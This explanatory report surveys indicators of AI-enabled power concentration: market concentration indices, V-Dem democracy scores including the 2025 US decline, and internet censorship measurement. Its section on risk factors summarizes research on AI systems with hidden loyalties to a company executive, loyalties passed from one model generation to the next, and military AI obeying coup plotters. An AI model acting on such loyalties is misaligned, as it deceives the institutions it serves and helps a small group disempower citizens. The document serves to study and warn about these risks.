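# Indicators and early warning signs of AI-enabled power concentration

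## What power concentration means and what an indicator can show

Power becomes concentrated when fewer people can get the outcomes they want despite resistance from others. Military coups, one-party rule and commercial monopolies are familiar forms. Artificial intelligence (AI) may add to these, because it could do the work of the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation every ruler and chief executive has needed until now. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts only a few dozen people working to reduce that risk. As a rough baseline, it reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. It also reports that over two billion people live in electoral democracies, while almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections.

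Researchers cannot measure power directly, so they use indicators, which are observable quantities or events that serve as evidence of it. Examples include a court's record of ruling against the government and the number of firms that can make advanced chips. Which indicators are worth collecting depends on what power is and how AI would concentrate it.

### Power and its extreme concentration

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts a definition by the sociologist Max Weber. Power is an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others", and it may be economic, political, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe). Power concentration is extreme if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor or group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the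 disempowerment becomes entrenched in the structure of society, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

An actor can acquire power through uneven access to AI software, which may develop slowly as one laboratory or country extends its lead, or suddenly if somebody steals or seizes a system. Uneven access to compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, can have the same effect. Even where access is equal, a government with a large security apparatus can gain power because it can do more with the same model than its citizens can. For entrenchment, Stead and Hobbs look at what has weakened past rulers' hold on power. Generals and ministers could turn on a ruler, workers could strike, rival states could apply pressure, and rulers died. AI could weaken each of these checks, including death, since values built into AI systems might outlive the people who chose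 them.

Other definitions are narrower or broader. 80,000 Hours reserves the term for a world in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future, so even a successful coup in a powerful country would only be a step towards it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also includes the unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality. This broader definition is easier to measure because income data are plentiful, but it mixes concentrated power with a possible result of it. Stead and Hobbs's definition separates the two, so it is more useful here.

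Their reference to resistance raises a difficulty, because nobody objects when the powerful have already shaped what people want, and that leaves no lost vote, dismissal or arrest to count. In an interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher on the subject, 80,000 Hours presents a scenario in which American voters are content because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what the public reads. Elections would continue, so an index based on how they are conducted might hardly change.

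### Three risk factors and the traces they would leave

Hadshar also wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. The paper, from the research institute Forethought, is the most detailed account of how AI could help a small group take over a state. It identifies three risk factors.

An AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader. Today even dictators depend on other people, and their reluctance to carry out unlawful orders is a check on power. A head of state who could replace soldiers and civil servants with obedient AI systems would escape that check, and would not have to replace all of them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that a military coup succeeds by convincing the armed forces that it has already succeeded. Davidson therefore thinks it could be enough for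 10 per cent of military AI systems to obey the plotters if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the institution that bought them while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. In 2025 this seemed very hard to do unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might reveal it. If AI takes over AI research, those people will no longer be involved, and one compromised generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next.

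The third factor is exclusive access to capabilities such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Access can narrow between projects, when rising costs drive developers out or a government merges them, and within a project, when executives keep the strongest model for themselves. Exclusive access makes the other two factors worse, because its holder can use the better AI to install loyalties that nobody else can detect. The April 2025 paper stressed that all three factors required AI far more capable than any that existed then, and that the two concerning loyalty also required armies or governments to have deployed it. Indicators collected before those conditions are met can therefore show little more than the preconditions for a coup.

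A loyal AI workforce reduces the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. Observers can in principle count these people, such as the officers who must pass on an order or the officials who must sign before an agency cuts off a benefit. Exclusive access reduces the number of suppliers, whether these are companies with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) or, inside one company, the staff with permission to use it. If a hidden loyalty works, outsiders cannot find it in a model's behaviour. Observers can instead count independent checks, meaning the bodies outside the developer's control that can examine the model's internals and training data and that have AI good enough for the job.

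These counts can move in different directions, so no single one can stand in for the others. A defence ministry might buy from five competing suppliers and instruct all five systems to put the president's orders first. The number of suppliers would still look healthy, but far fewer people could refuse an order.

### Counting suppliers: the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Of the three, the number of suppliers has the longest history of measurement, because competition authorities need it to judge mergers. Their usual tool is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market, with shares in per cent:

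HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, it is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index ranges from near 0 for a market with many small firms to 10,000 for a market with one. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index depends on how unequal the firms are as well as how many there are. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives an example of four firms closer in size, with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, for which the index is 2,600. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, which is about 3.3 for the market at 3,000. A merger of two firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, so a merger of the firms with 20 and 10 per cent would raise it by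 400, to 3,400.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it issued with the Federal Trade Commission in 2023, sets the cut-offs in force in the United States. The agencies generally call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800. They presume a merger unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30 per cent of the market. The companies may rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the figures lie above the thresholds. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, still refers to these guidelines as the agencies' standard.

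The cut-offs are conventions. The agencies first set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800 in 1982. In 2010 they raised it to 2,500, with markets counted as moderately concentrated from 1,500, as the law firm Paul, Weiss recounts in *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*, and in 2023 they returned it to 1,800. A market of five equal firms, which scores 2,000, thus went from moderately to highly concentrated in 2023 with no change in market shares.

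### The vocabulary of measurement

An indicator's level and trend can give different impressions. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which charts business ties between companies from December 2022 to June 2026, finds that concentration rose even as the number of companies grew. Someone who looked only at the number of companies would have concluded that the field was opening up.

Validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what its users take it to measure. The HHI for AI compute and hardware in the same study shows how validity can fail. It is 0.054, or 540 on the usual scale of 0 to 10,000, which is what about eighteen equal firms would produce. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses market shares and calculates an HHI of 8,100 for the advanced packaging of chips, one step in making that hardware. Both calculations can be correct because they measure different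 things. The first squares each company's share of recorded business ties, so a minor reseller's contract may count as much as a contract with the only firm that can do the job. Only the second bears on whether a buyer could go elsewhere, and the HHI is normally based on market strength, as the first study notes. Neither HHI measures who makes decisions inside a company, so a firm with a watchful board and a firm controlled by one man add the same amount if they have shares of the same size.

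Reliability, a separate property, means that the same procedure gives the same result when somebody repeats it. Two analysts with the same table of market shares will always compute the same HHI, but they may produce different tables if they disagree on where the market ends. Akimitsu cites work by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues showing that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. With expert-coded measures, where country specialists score answers to fixed questions, two specialists may judge the same court or election differently.

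A leading indicator changes before the outcome it warns of, and a lagging indicator changes after it. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, proposes tracking how much AI helps with political manoeuvring and how loyal somebody can make it. Both would be leading indicators. A purge of judges comes late, when a takeover is already under way. Measuring how early an indicator changes requires a date for the outcome. Military coups have one, but what Davidson calls an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own office one at a time, often does not. He takes Venezuela as the clearest case. It was a healthy democracy for decades and most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020, but he does not claim to know the day it changed.

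An indicator becomes an alarm once someone sets a threshold that triggers it. Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger the alarm, and specificity is the share of non-events that don't. Lowering the threshold normally raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. When the American agencies lowered their threshold from 2,500 to 1,800, they could expect to catch more harmful mergers but also to stop more harmless ones. The risk of stopping harmless mergers is one reason to let companies rebut the presumption.

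People who receive an alarm mostly want to know its precision, the share of alarms that the event then follows. That depends on the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the whole group under watch:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

For an event as rare as a coup, the second term in the denominator can be much larger than the first, so that most alarms are false even if the alarm is a good one. Extreme AI-driven concentration has never happened, so nobody can estimate the sensitivity of an alarm for it. Analysts have to rely on events that have a record, such as coups and democratic breakdowns, and assume that AI-driven concentration would produce similar warning signs. The risk factors above give some reason to doubt that assumption, because a plotter who needs fewer accomplices has fewer people who might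 reveal the plot.

### Is power concentrating, is AI the cause, and can it still be reversed?

These are separate questions, and an indicator that helps answer one may not help answer the others. One expert in the survey of 272 calls the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, "fairly conclusive", since most of the ten are now AI companies. The figure shows that investors expect a few firms to earn a large part of future profits, but not whether those firms can get their way against a government or whether AI gave them that ability.

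Attributing power concentration to AI requires a comparison with what would happen without it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that because economic shocks, misinformation and military errors all occur without advanced AI, an analyst has to show how AI changes their likelihood, scale or speed in a given setting. The same applies to power concentration. Leaders packed courts long before language models existed, so a falling democracy score is evidence of concentration but does not by itself show that AI contributed. Better evidence would come from comparing agencies that automated a function with similar agencies that did not. A constitutional court can act against a power grab without settling whether AI contributed, but a legislature needs to settle that question before deciding whether to restrict the government's use of AI.

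The third question matters most because one objection to the whole enterprise is that concentration need not do any harm. Akimitsu reports the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market may concentrate simply because efficient firms win customers. Stead and Hobbs themselves hold that power harms people only when somebody uses it to disempower them. 80,000 Hours lists arguments against its own position, including that concentration might reduce other dangers from AI and that the future might turn out all right anyway. Sienicki and Sienicki add that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe either, because somebody must still be able to monitor and govern its use.

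These points are fair, and they show that a high index doesn't by itself imply a catastrophe. But it would be a mistake to wait for harm. As long as other people can still undo a concentration of power, a benign one is tolerable and a harmful one is a problem for ordinary politics. Once they can't, the outcome depends on the character of whoever holds the power and whoever comes next. 80,000 Hours expects such power to reinforce itself, as those who hold it use their AI to secure their position. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, claiming that the concentration already under way in AI infrastructure "will be nearly impossible to reverse once established". It points to the consolidation of cloud computing among a few providers, which is evidence that a market has concentrated but doesn't establish that nobody could break the concentration up.

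Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing a system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Claims of permanent disempowerment, in their view, still need to explain why correction would fail. Each of the three conditions suggests something to observe: when an official last overruled the system and whether the ruling held, how many months an agency would need to change supplier, and whether the last attempt by a board or a parliament to limit its leader succeeded.

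It is hard to tell whether a safeguard still works if nobody has used it. A board that has not dismissed a chief executive in ten years may be satisfied or powerless, and its minutes may not show which. Real attempts at correction are the best evidence, but they are rare. Deliberate trials can partly make up for this, at least when the question is whether a supplier can be replaced. For example, a public service could run for a week without its main AI supplier.

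## Democracy indices and how they detect autocratization

Democracy indices score each country's institutions every year, so researchers can identify the year a decline like Venezuela's began and measure its size. Political scientists call a substantial and sustained decline autocratization, whatever level of democracy the country starts from. The most detailed scores come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. According to V-Dem's annual *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026), the dataset covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025 and involves more than 4,200 scholars and country experts.

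If a leader used AI to escape oversight by the courts, the parliament or the press, V-Dem's scores should eventually fall, because V-Dem measures the strength of those checks. The length of the delay depends on how V-Dem produces its scores.

### From an expert's answer to a country's score

V-Dem asks its experts, for example, whether a country is free from political killings. They choose an answer from 0 (the state kills opponents systematically, usually with its leaders' approval) to 4 (there are no such killings). Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that nobody can just look up the answer, since many governments hide what they do. About five experts independently rate each country and year.

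V-Dem combines experts' answers with a statistical model instead of averaging them, because experts read the scale differently. One may consider a right "somewhat respected" when another considers it "mostly respected". In the model, each country has a true level z on a continuous scale. An expert perceives z with some error and picks the category that she thinks covers the level she perceives. Suppose that z is 0.3 and two experts both perceive it correctly. If one moves from answer 2 to answer 3 at 0 and the other at 0.5, the first will answer 3 and the second 2, although they agree about the country.

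The probability that an expert gives answer k is

Pr(answer = k) = F(γₖ − βz) − F(γₖ₋₁ − βz)

where F is the cumulative distribution of errors, the γs are the expert's personal limits between categories and β is her reliability. If β is close to 0, her answers hardly respond to z and the model learns little from them. The model estimates the country levels, the limits and the reliabilities together, from all the answers to a question.

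To compare how experts in different countries use the rating scale, the model needs some of them to have rated the same thing, but most experts rate only their own country. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period. It also asks experts to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. Everyone who reads a vignette has the same information, so differences in their ratings reveal differences in how they use the scale. The response rate among returning experts has often approached 80 per cent. Even so, Pemstein and colleagues report that on any given question one to three countries have no link to the rest of the network, so the model can barely adjust their scores.

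V-Dem gives each estimate an uncertainty interval. If every expert gives the same rating for thirty years in a row, the model counts those years as one observation, because the experts probably judged the period as a whole. This widens the intervals. V-Dem considers a change significant only if the intervals of the two estimates do not overlap. This strict test prevents some false alarms but delays the detection of some real changes.

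V-Dem also helps early detection by not tying each year's score to the year before, so a sudden collapse can appear at full size in the year it happens. Linking years is common practice for data of this kind, but when V-Dem's modellers tried it, it smoothed out sudden breaks. Germany's scores for political killings during the Holocaust, for example, came out better than the experts had intended because the country's good record after the war pulled them up.

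V-Dem then combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) has five components: clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), freedom of expression (X), suffrage (S) and elected officials (O).

EDI = ½ × (C × A × X × S × O) + ½ × (C/4 + A/4 + X/4 + S/8 + O/8)

The first half of the formula multiplies the component scores, so a very low score on one makes the whole product low, and universal suffrage cannot make up for a banned opposition. The second half is a weighted average, so a zero on one component does not reduce the whole index to zero. The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) adds a liberal component, L, which combines legislative constraints on the executive, judicial constraints, and equality before the law with individual liberties.

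LDI = ¼ × EDI^1.585 + ¼ × L + ½ × EDI^1.585 × L

The exponent lowers middling electoral scores, for example from 0.5 to 0.33. A country needs both fair elections and working checks on its government to score well.

### When a decline counts as an episode

Scores wobble, so V-Dem needs a rule for separating autocratization from noise. Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, set it out. An episode starts with a fall of at least 0.01 in the EDI within one year, and it counts only if the falls add up to at least 0.10. It ends in the last year with a fall of 0.01 or more before one of the following happens:

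- the index rises by at least 0.03 in a single year
- it rises by at least 0.10 in total over five years
- five years pass without another fall of 0.01
- the country makes a transition to democracy.

The documentation for V-Dem's *get_eps*, the software function that applies the rule, listed the same numerical thresholds in June 2025. It gives the usual length of an electoral cycle as the reason for the five years.

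A country qualifies only after losing a total of 0.10, so slower declines take longer to detect. The number of years needed is 0.10 divided by the yearly fall, rounded up. A country that loses 0.02 a year qualifies in its fifth year, and one that loses 0.06 a year qualifies in its second. To flag declines sooner, Nord and colleagues use two lower thresholds, calling a change of 0.05 a near miss and putting a country on a Watchlist at 0.075. The table shows the year in which a country losing a constant amount would reach each threshold.

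| Yearly fall in the EDI | Near miss (0.05) | Watchlist (0.075) | Episode (0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | year 5 | year 8 | year 10 |
| 0.02 | year 3 | year 4 | year 5 |
| 0.03 | year 2 | year 3 | year 4 |
| 0.06 | year 1 | year 2 | year 2 |
| 0.10 | year 1 | year 1 | year 1 |

Publication adds to the delay. V-Dem released its data for 2025 in March 2026, so a decline that began in January 2025 was fourteen months old when the public could first see it. For the country losing 0.02 a year, the official label would arrive more than five years after the decline began, by which time its leader might have won a second election. Forecasts built on V-Dem data are subject to the same publication delay. A country that never loses as much as 0.01 in one year would not start an episode.

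Declines are usually slow. Nord and colleagues find that Viktor Orbán took over four years to lower Hungary's LDI score by as much as the US score recently fell. Aleksandar Vučić took eight years in Serbia, and Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Türkiye each took about ten.

The rule uses only the EDI, which leaves out legislative and judicial constraints, and this limitation matters more for power concentration than the delay. A president who stripped parliament and the courts of all influence, but left elections and the press alone, could greatly lower the LDI without triggering an episode.

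Small changes in score can also move a country near a threshold into a different category. Sierra Leone and Sudan were on the full list of autocratizing countries in the 2025 report and fell just short of it in 2026. South Korea went from that list to the Watchlist of potential democratizers within a year. V-Dem also recalculates the whole dataset annually, including scores for past years, so an institution basing a decision on the 0.10 threshold would have to specify the edition. In the 2026 edition, 44 countries with 41 per cent of the world's population were autocratizing, ten of them newly identified.

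### The United States in the 2026 report

The United States is the most important recent test of how V-Dem's measures behave in a fast decline, and most of the leading AI companies are based there. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues call the 2025 drop the largest one-year decline in American history, in data going back to 1789. The country's rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179, and V-Dem reclassified it from a liberal to an electoral democracy. Its score on the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in 2025, which was enough in one year to meet the total decline V-Dem requires for an autocratization episode. V-Dem dates the start of the US episode to 2024.

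Legislative constraints fell furthest, from 0.86 to 0.61. The report describes this as a loss of one-third, but it is 29 per cent. Judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Between 2023 and 2025, freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73, and equality before the law and civil rights from 0.94 to 0.82. The legislative figure draws on expert answers about whether Congress supervises and investigates the executive. On a 0–4 scale, executive oversight fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, and investigation in practice from 3.7 to 2.3.

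Some of what the experts were judging can be counted. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. He dismissed independent inspectors general in at least 17 agencies. These figures are consistent with power moving to the president, but they do not prove it, because Congress may pass the same laws whether it agrees with a president or has given in to him. The experts have to judge what Congress would do about a serious abuse, which makes their answers useful but also open to dispute.

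V-Dem's 2026 report includes a commentary by four of the project's five principal investigators, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell. They defend the data, including the decline in the American scores, which they attribute mostly to lost media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the executive to account. But they disagree with some of the report's interpretations. Its headline finding is that democracy for the average person has returned to its 1978 level. This depends on weighting countries by population, so India and the United States drive much of the trend. If every country counts equally, the world is back at its 1995 level. The equally weighted Liberal Democracy Index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 between 2024 and 2025, and the change was not statistically significant in 175 of 179 countries.

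Nord and colleagues defend weighting by population because democracy is rule by the people, so the number of people who enjoy it matters. This is a reasonable way to describe the state of the world, but country scores are more useful for a warning system. Power is seized in particular countries, and a world average can hide a severe decline in one of them.

### What the November 2026 midterms can change

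V-Dem asks its experts about the quality of a country's elections only in election years. The US election scores for 2025 therefore rest on the 2024 elections, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair. After the congressional elections on 3 November 2026, the experts will score indicators such as voting irregularities, government intimidation and the independence of election authorities, all of which worsened during Trump's first term.

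Under the formulas above, an EDI of 0.74 implies a clean elections score of about 0.90, with freedom of expression at 0.73, freedom of association at 0.91, and suffrage and elected officials taken as 1. If the clean elections score dropped to 0.70 and nothing else changed, the EDI would fall to about 0.65 and the LDI to about 0.50. A perfect clean elections score would raise them only to about 0.79 and 0.61.

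Clean midterms could also take the United States off the list of autocratizing countries, even if Congress investigated as little as before. If the clean elections score rose from 0.90 to 0.97, the EDI would rise by about 0.03, and under V-Dem's rule a one-year rise of that size ends an episode of autocratization.

Two federal actions give reason to expect a lower score. The Department of Justice has asked nearly every state for election records and voter lists and has sued the 24 that refused. In March 2025 Trump ordered that voters prove their citizenship when registering, although courts have blocked many of the order's provisions. These actions are signs of what the administration wants, but the experts will score the vote that takes place.

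If V-Dem keeps to its usual timetable, the result will appear around March 2027. The members elected in the November midterms take their seats in January 2027, so any revival of congressional oversight would appear in the data for 2027, which V-Dem would publish in spring 2028.

### Other indices, expert surveys and event trackers

Other organisations measure much the same thing with different methods. Freedom House, an American non-profit, publishes a yearly score out of 100. Its analysts answer 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, each worth up to four points, and outside advisers review the results. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research business, averages 60 questions into a yearly score from 0 to 10, drawing partly on opinion surveys. Polity, an older academic dataset, runs from −10 to +10 and concentrates on how a country chooses its executive, what limits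 the executive's power and how open political competition is. These three indices do not model differences between coders the way V-Dem does, so their scores are easier to trace but come with less information about uncertainty.

The indices also set different thresholds. Freedom House rated the United States "Free" for 2024, with 84 points, a year before V-Dem stopped classifying it as a liberal democracy. The EIU had classified it as a "flawed democracy" since 2016. Polity scored it at 5 for the end of 2020, one point below its threshold for a democracy, and back at 8 for 2021. A country's category therefore depends heavily on which organisation assigns it, and a change within one index is better evidence than a difference between two.

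Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, publishes results faster than V-Dem because it covers one country and asks a simpler question. Several times a year it asks hundreds of colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, over a year before V-Dem published its figure for 2025. But a single overall rating doesn't show which institution has weakened, and respondents may be reacting to the week's news.

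Event trackers can be even faster, since their compilers can add an act as soon as somebody reports it. The Trump Action Tracker, led by Christina Pagel, a professor at University College London, lists actions and statements that resemble those of authoritarian governments. Nord and colleagues cite its count of 2,651 entries, including 704 that directly undermine democracy and 689 that suppress dissent. Anyone can check the entries, whereas an expert's rating can't be checked this way. But the total combines remarks with deeds, and a threat on social media counts as much as a dismissal. The tracker also has no equivalent for earlier presidents, so there is no base rate for judging whether 704 is exceptional. Trackers are most useful for deciding where to look, for instance when several entries in one month concern the same court.

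V-Dem still counts the United States as a democracy. Steven Levitsky, a Harvard political scientist, considers its government some kind of authoritarian regime. The Steady State, an organisation of more than 300 former national security and intelligence professionals, sees the country moving into competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue but the government tilts them in its favour. All three agree that the country is becoming less democratic, but they differ on how far it has gone, partly because V-Dem's category for 2025 still relies on the 2024 election.

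### Are the experts too pessimistic?

In 2024, Andrew Little and Anne Meng challenged the use of expert ratings to measure democratic decline. They collected measures that need little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections and whether leaders respect term limits, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They explained the gap between these measures and the expert ratings by arguing that experts had absorbed pessimistic accounts of world democracy and marked down their own countries. V-Dem would then combine the lower ratings and report a global decline, which would make experts even more pessimistic.

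Knutsen and other defenders of expert coding replied that objective measures have their own errors and biases. An incumbent can lose an election he tried to rig, and leaders may choose methods that leave no countable trace. Expert scores and objective counts still largely agree about elections, and differ on aspects of democracy where there is less to count. In their commentary in the 2026 report, V-Dem's principal investigators show that the average quality of elections has stayed flat over the past decade in countries that still hold them. The decline is mainly in freedom of expression and association, and more recently in rule by elected officials because coups have returned.

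Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the charge of pessimism on 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who coded in 2024. Most were pessimistic, with 88 per cent thinking that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade and 68 per cent expecting it to decline over the next. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country. The causation could run either way, however, because an expert who has watched her own country deteriorate may assume that others are doing the same.

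To separate the two, the researchers randomly chose about half of the experts to answer the question about the world first. If thinking about global decline makes people more negative about their own country, this group should have given lower ratings. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), its average was 0.31, against 0.35 for the others. The difference of −0.04 has a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to 0.02, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers also asked whether local restaurants had improved. On this question, the group asked about the world first was clearly more negative, by 0.08, with an interval from −0.14 to −0.02. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that thinking about global decline can make experts more negative in general, but not about the subject they know best.

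The data support that conclusion only weakly. The interval for democracy includes −0.08, so the effect for democracy may be as large as the effect for restaurants. A single question is also a weaker source of pessimism than ten years of headlines, which both groups had already seen. The experts volunteered for the survey, and two of V-Dem's principal investigators co-authored it.

A further test compared experts' opinions about democratic trends with changes in their V-Dem ratings between 2012 and 2023. For the questions that feed the LDI, the coefficient was 0.16 for opinions about their own country's trend and 0.09 for opinions about the world's past trend. The researchers interpret this as a sign that experts rely more on local knowledge. The second coefficient is still statistically significant, but because it comes from a separate regression, it doesn't show how much global pessimism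 influences ratings once local knowledge is taken into account. Together, the results make a large bias unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

A small bias could matter for the world average, which moves by thousandths, but it cannot explain the American score. General pessimism about democracy would have lowered ratings in many countries, yet in 2025 the American LDI fell by 0.18 while the world average fell by 0.002. The experts who rate the United States, many of whom may dislike Trump, could have a bias of their own, and the survey did not test for it. The best safeguard is to compare their answers with evidence that does not depend on expert judgment, such as dismissals, court orders that the government has ignored and the number of congressional investigations.

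### What a country score leaves out

V-Dem scores countries, mostly by year. Its experts can enter the exact date of a change, but many rate whole years, and V-Dem publishes the results only once a year. That is often enough to track a democracy eroding over two or three elections. It would help little if a small group used AI to take over a state within months, the scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and Finnveden describe.

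The scores also cannot show whether AI contributed to a change. By some estimates, more than 300,000 employees left the American federal government in 2025, many through layoffs and voluntary departures initiated by the Department of Government Efficiency. V-Dem's indicator for rigorous and impartial public administration fell significantly. It would have fallen in the same way whether the administration left the jobs vacant, filled them with loyalists or gave the work to AI systems that carry out any order, although only the last would be AI-enabled concentration. V-Dem runs a separate survey on digital repression, but its main indices include no question about who or what carries out a government's decisions.

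The indices don't score companies, so a company's power affects them only through something that V-Dem asks about a country. In 2024 Jeff Bezos, who owns the *Washington Post*, stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and Nord and colleagues think events of this kind probably contributed to the lower American score for freedom of expression that year. If the head of an AI company gained similar influence over what a chatbot tells hundreds of millions of people, experts might record some of it under media bias, country by country. If he used his company's best model to privately gain influence over a government, experts would have nothing to record until the effects became public.

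## Data on digital repression, internet control and state surveillance

Digital repression is the use of the internet, phones, cameras and the data they produce to keep people from speaking, organising or finding things out. A government might block a news site, cut off a province's mobile internet during protests, or pick demonstrators out of a crowd with facial recognition. These methods matter for power concentration because they need few people. Reading a city's letters took a large secret police force, but a government can cut off a city's internet in an afternoon with a short order to a handful of providers.

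Researchers who track these methods record capacity (what a government could do), use (what it does) or effect (what changes as a result, such as fewer protests). Capacity usually comes first, so it is the most promising basis for a leading indicator. Effect is the hardest to establish.

### Surveys of experts

The Digital Society Project runs its survey on V-Dem's infrastructure, with the same network of experts and statistical model as the democracy indices. *Digital Society Project Dataset v8* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) covers 179 countries from 2000 to 2025. For both website filtering and internet shutdowns, experts answer one question about the government's capacity and another about its practice. The earliest warning available from the survey is a rise in the capacity score while the practice score stays flat, which means the government has acquired a tool it has not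 yet used much. But experts probably judge capacity partly from past use, so they may overlook tools that the government has never used.

In the *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (2026), Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues advise against using scores based on three or fewer experts, because one expert can then change the score too much. This shortage of experts mostly affects countries with small populations. Facebook paid for the first round of data collection, although the survey is partly about its own platform. The experts also answer questions about social media monitoring and arrests for political content, but none about facial recognition, phone hacking or AI.

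Freedom House also scores countries' internet freedom from 0 to 100, using 21 questions. *Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries between June 2025 and May 2026 and improved in 8. Freedom House counts this as the sixteenth consecutive year of global decline. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports that China, Iran and Myanmar share the lowest score, 9, and Estonia has the highest, 91 (*ইন্টারনেট স্বাধীনতায় বাংলাদেশের উন্নতি, গণমাধ্যম নিয়ে উদ্বেগ*, 2026).

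The year before, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) covered 72 countries and found that internet freedom had declined in 27 and improved in 17. The share in decline therefore rose from 37.5 to 42 per cent, but this is poor evidence of a worsening trend because the two editions cover different groups of countries. Freedom House paused coverage of 34 countries after the 2025 edition and chose the remaining 38 to represent a range of regions and regimes.

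An unchanged or rising score can also hide continuing restrictions. The United States stayed at 73 in 2026, and Vesteinsson explains that the restrictions behind its three-point fall in the previous edition had persisted. Bangladesh, the most improved country for the second year running, rose from 45 to 50. Prothom Alo attributes four of the five points to better access, as the country had gone a year without a shutdown for the first time since 2016. Yet by May 2026, more than 280 Bangladeshi journalists faced politicised charges, mostly over their coverage of the 2024 uprising.

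### How a probe detects a blocked website

Network measurement depends on tests that other people can repeat. The best-known project, the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), gives volunteers an app that checks a list of websites from their own connection. For each site, the test works roughly like this:

1. The app looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, usually through the volunteer's own provider.
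2. It tries to connect to that address.
3. It requests the page and records what comes back, which may be the page, a different page, an error or nothing.
4. A control server on an uncensored network requests the same site.
5. OONI's software compares the two results. If both attempts failed, the site itself is probably down. If only the volunteer's failed, or the two pages differ greatly, the software marks an anomaly.

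An anomaly alone does not prove censorship, because large sites use different addresses in different countries and weak connections can fail on their own. OONI treats a block as confirmed when a volunteer receives a known block page, such as a notice that the site is illegal.

The step at which an attempt to reach a website fails helps show how the site is blocked. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), an audit of the non-profit's own shutdown records, reports that OONI and two other groups found many attempts failing at the connection step in Myanmar after the 2021 coup, which pointed to blocking by numerical (IP) address as the main method. Some providers instead falsified the address lookup (DNS) and sent users to a block page. The mixture suggested that each provider was carrying out the order in its own way, as providers in Russia also do.

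Who carries out internet blocking can matter more for power concentration than which sites are blocked. A government that relies on many companies to block sites needs all of them to cooperate, and a slow or reluctant one leaves a gap. Kyrgyzstan's president, Sadyr Japarov, removed most of that dependence in July 2025. Vesteinsson reports that he ordered every provider to route its international traffic through ElKat, a company the state had nationalised earlier that month. One state company could then filter all traffic crossing the border, though tests of individual websites might have shown no change that day.

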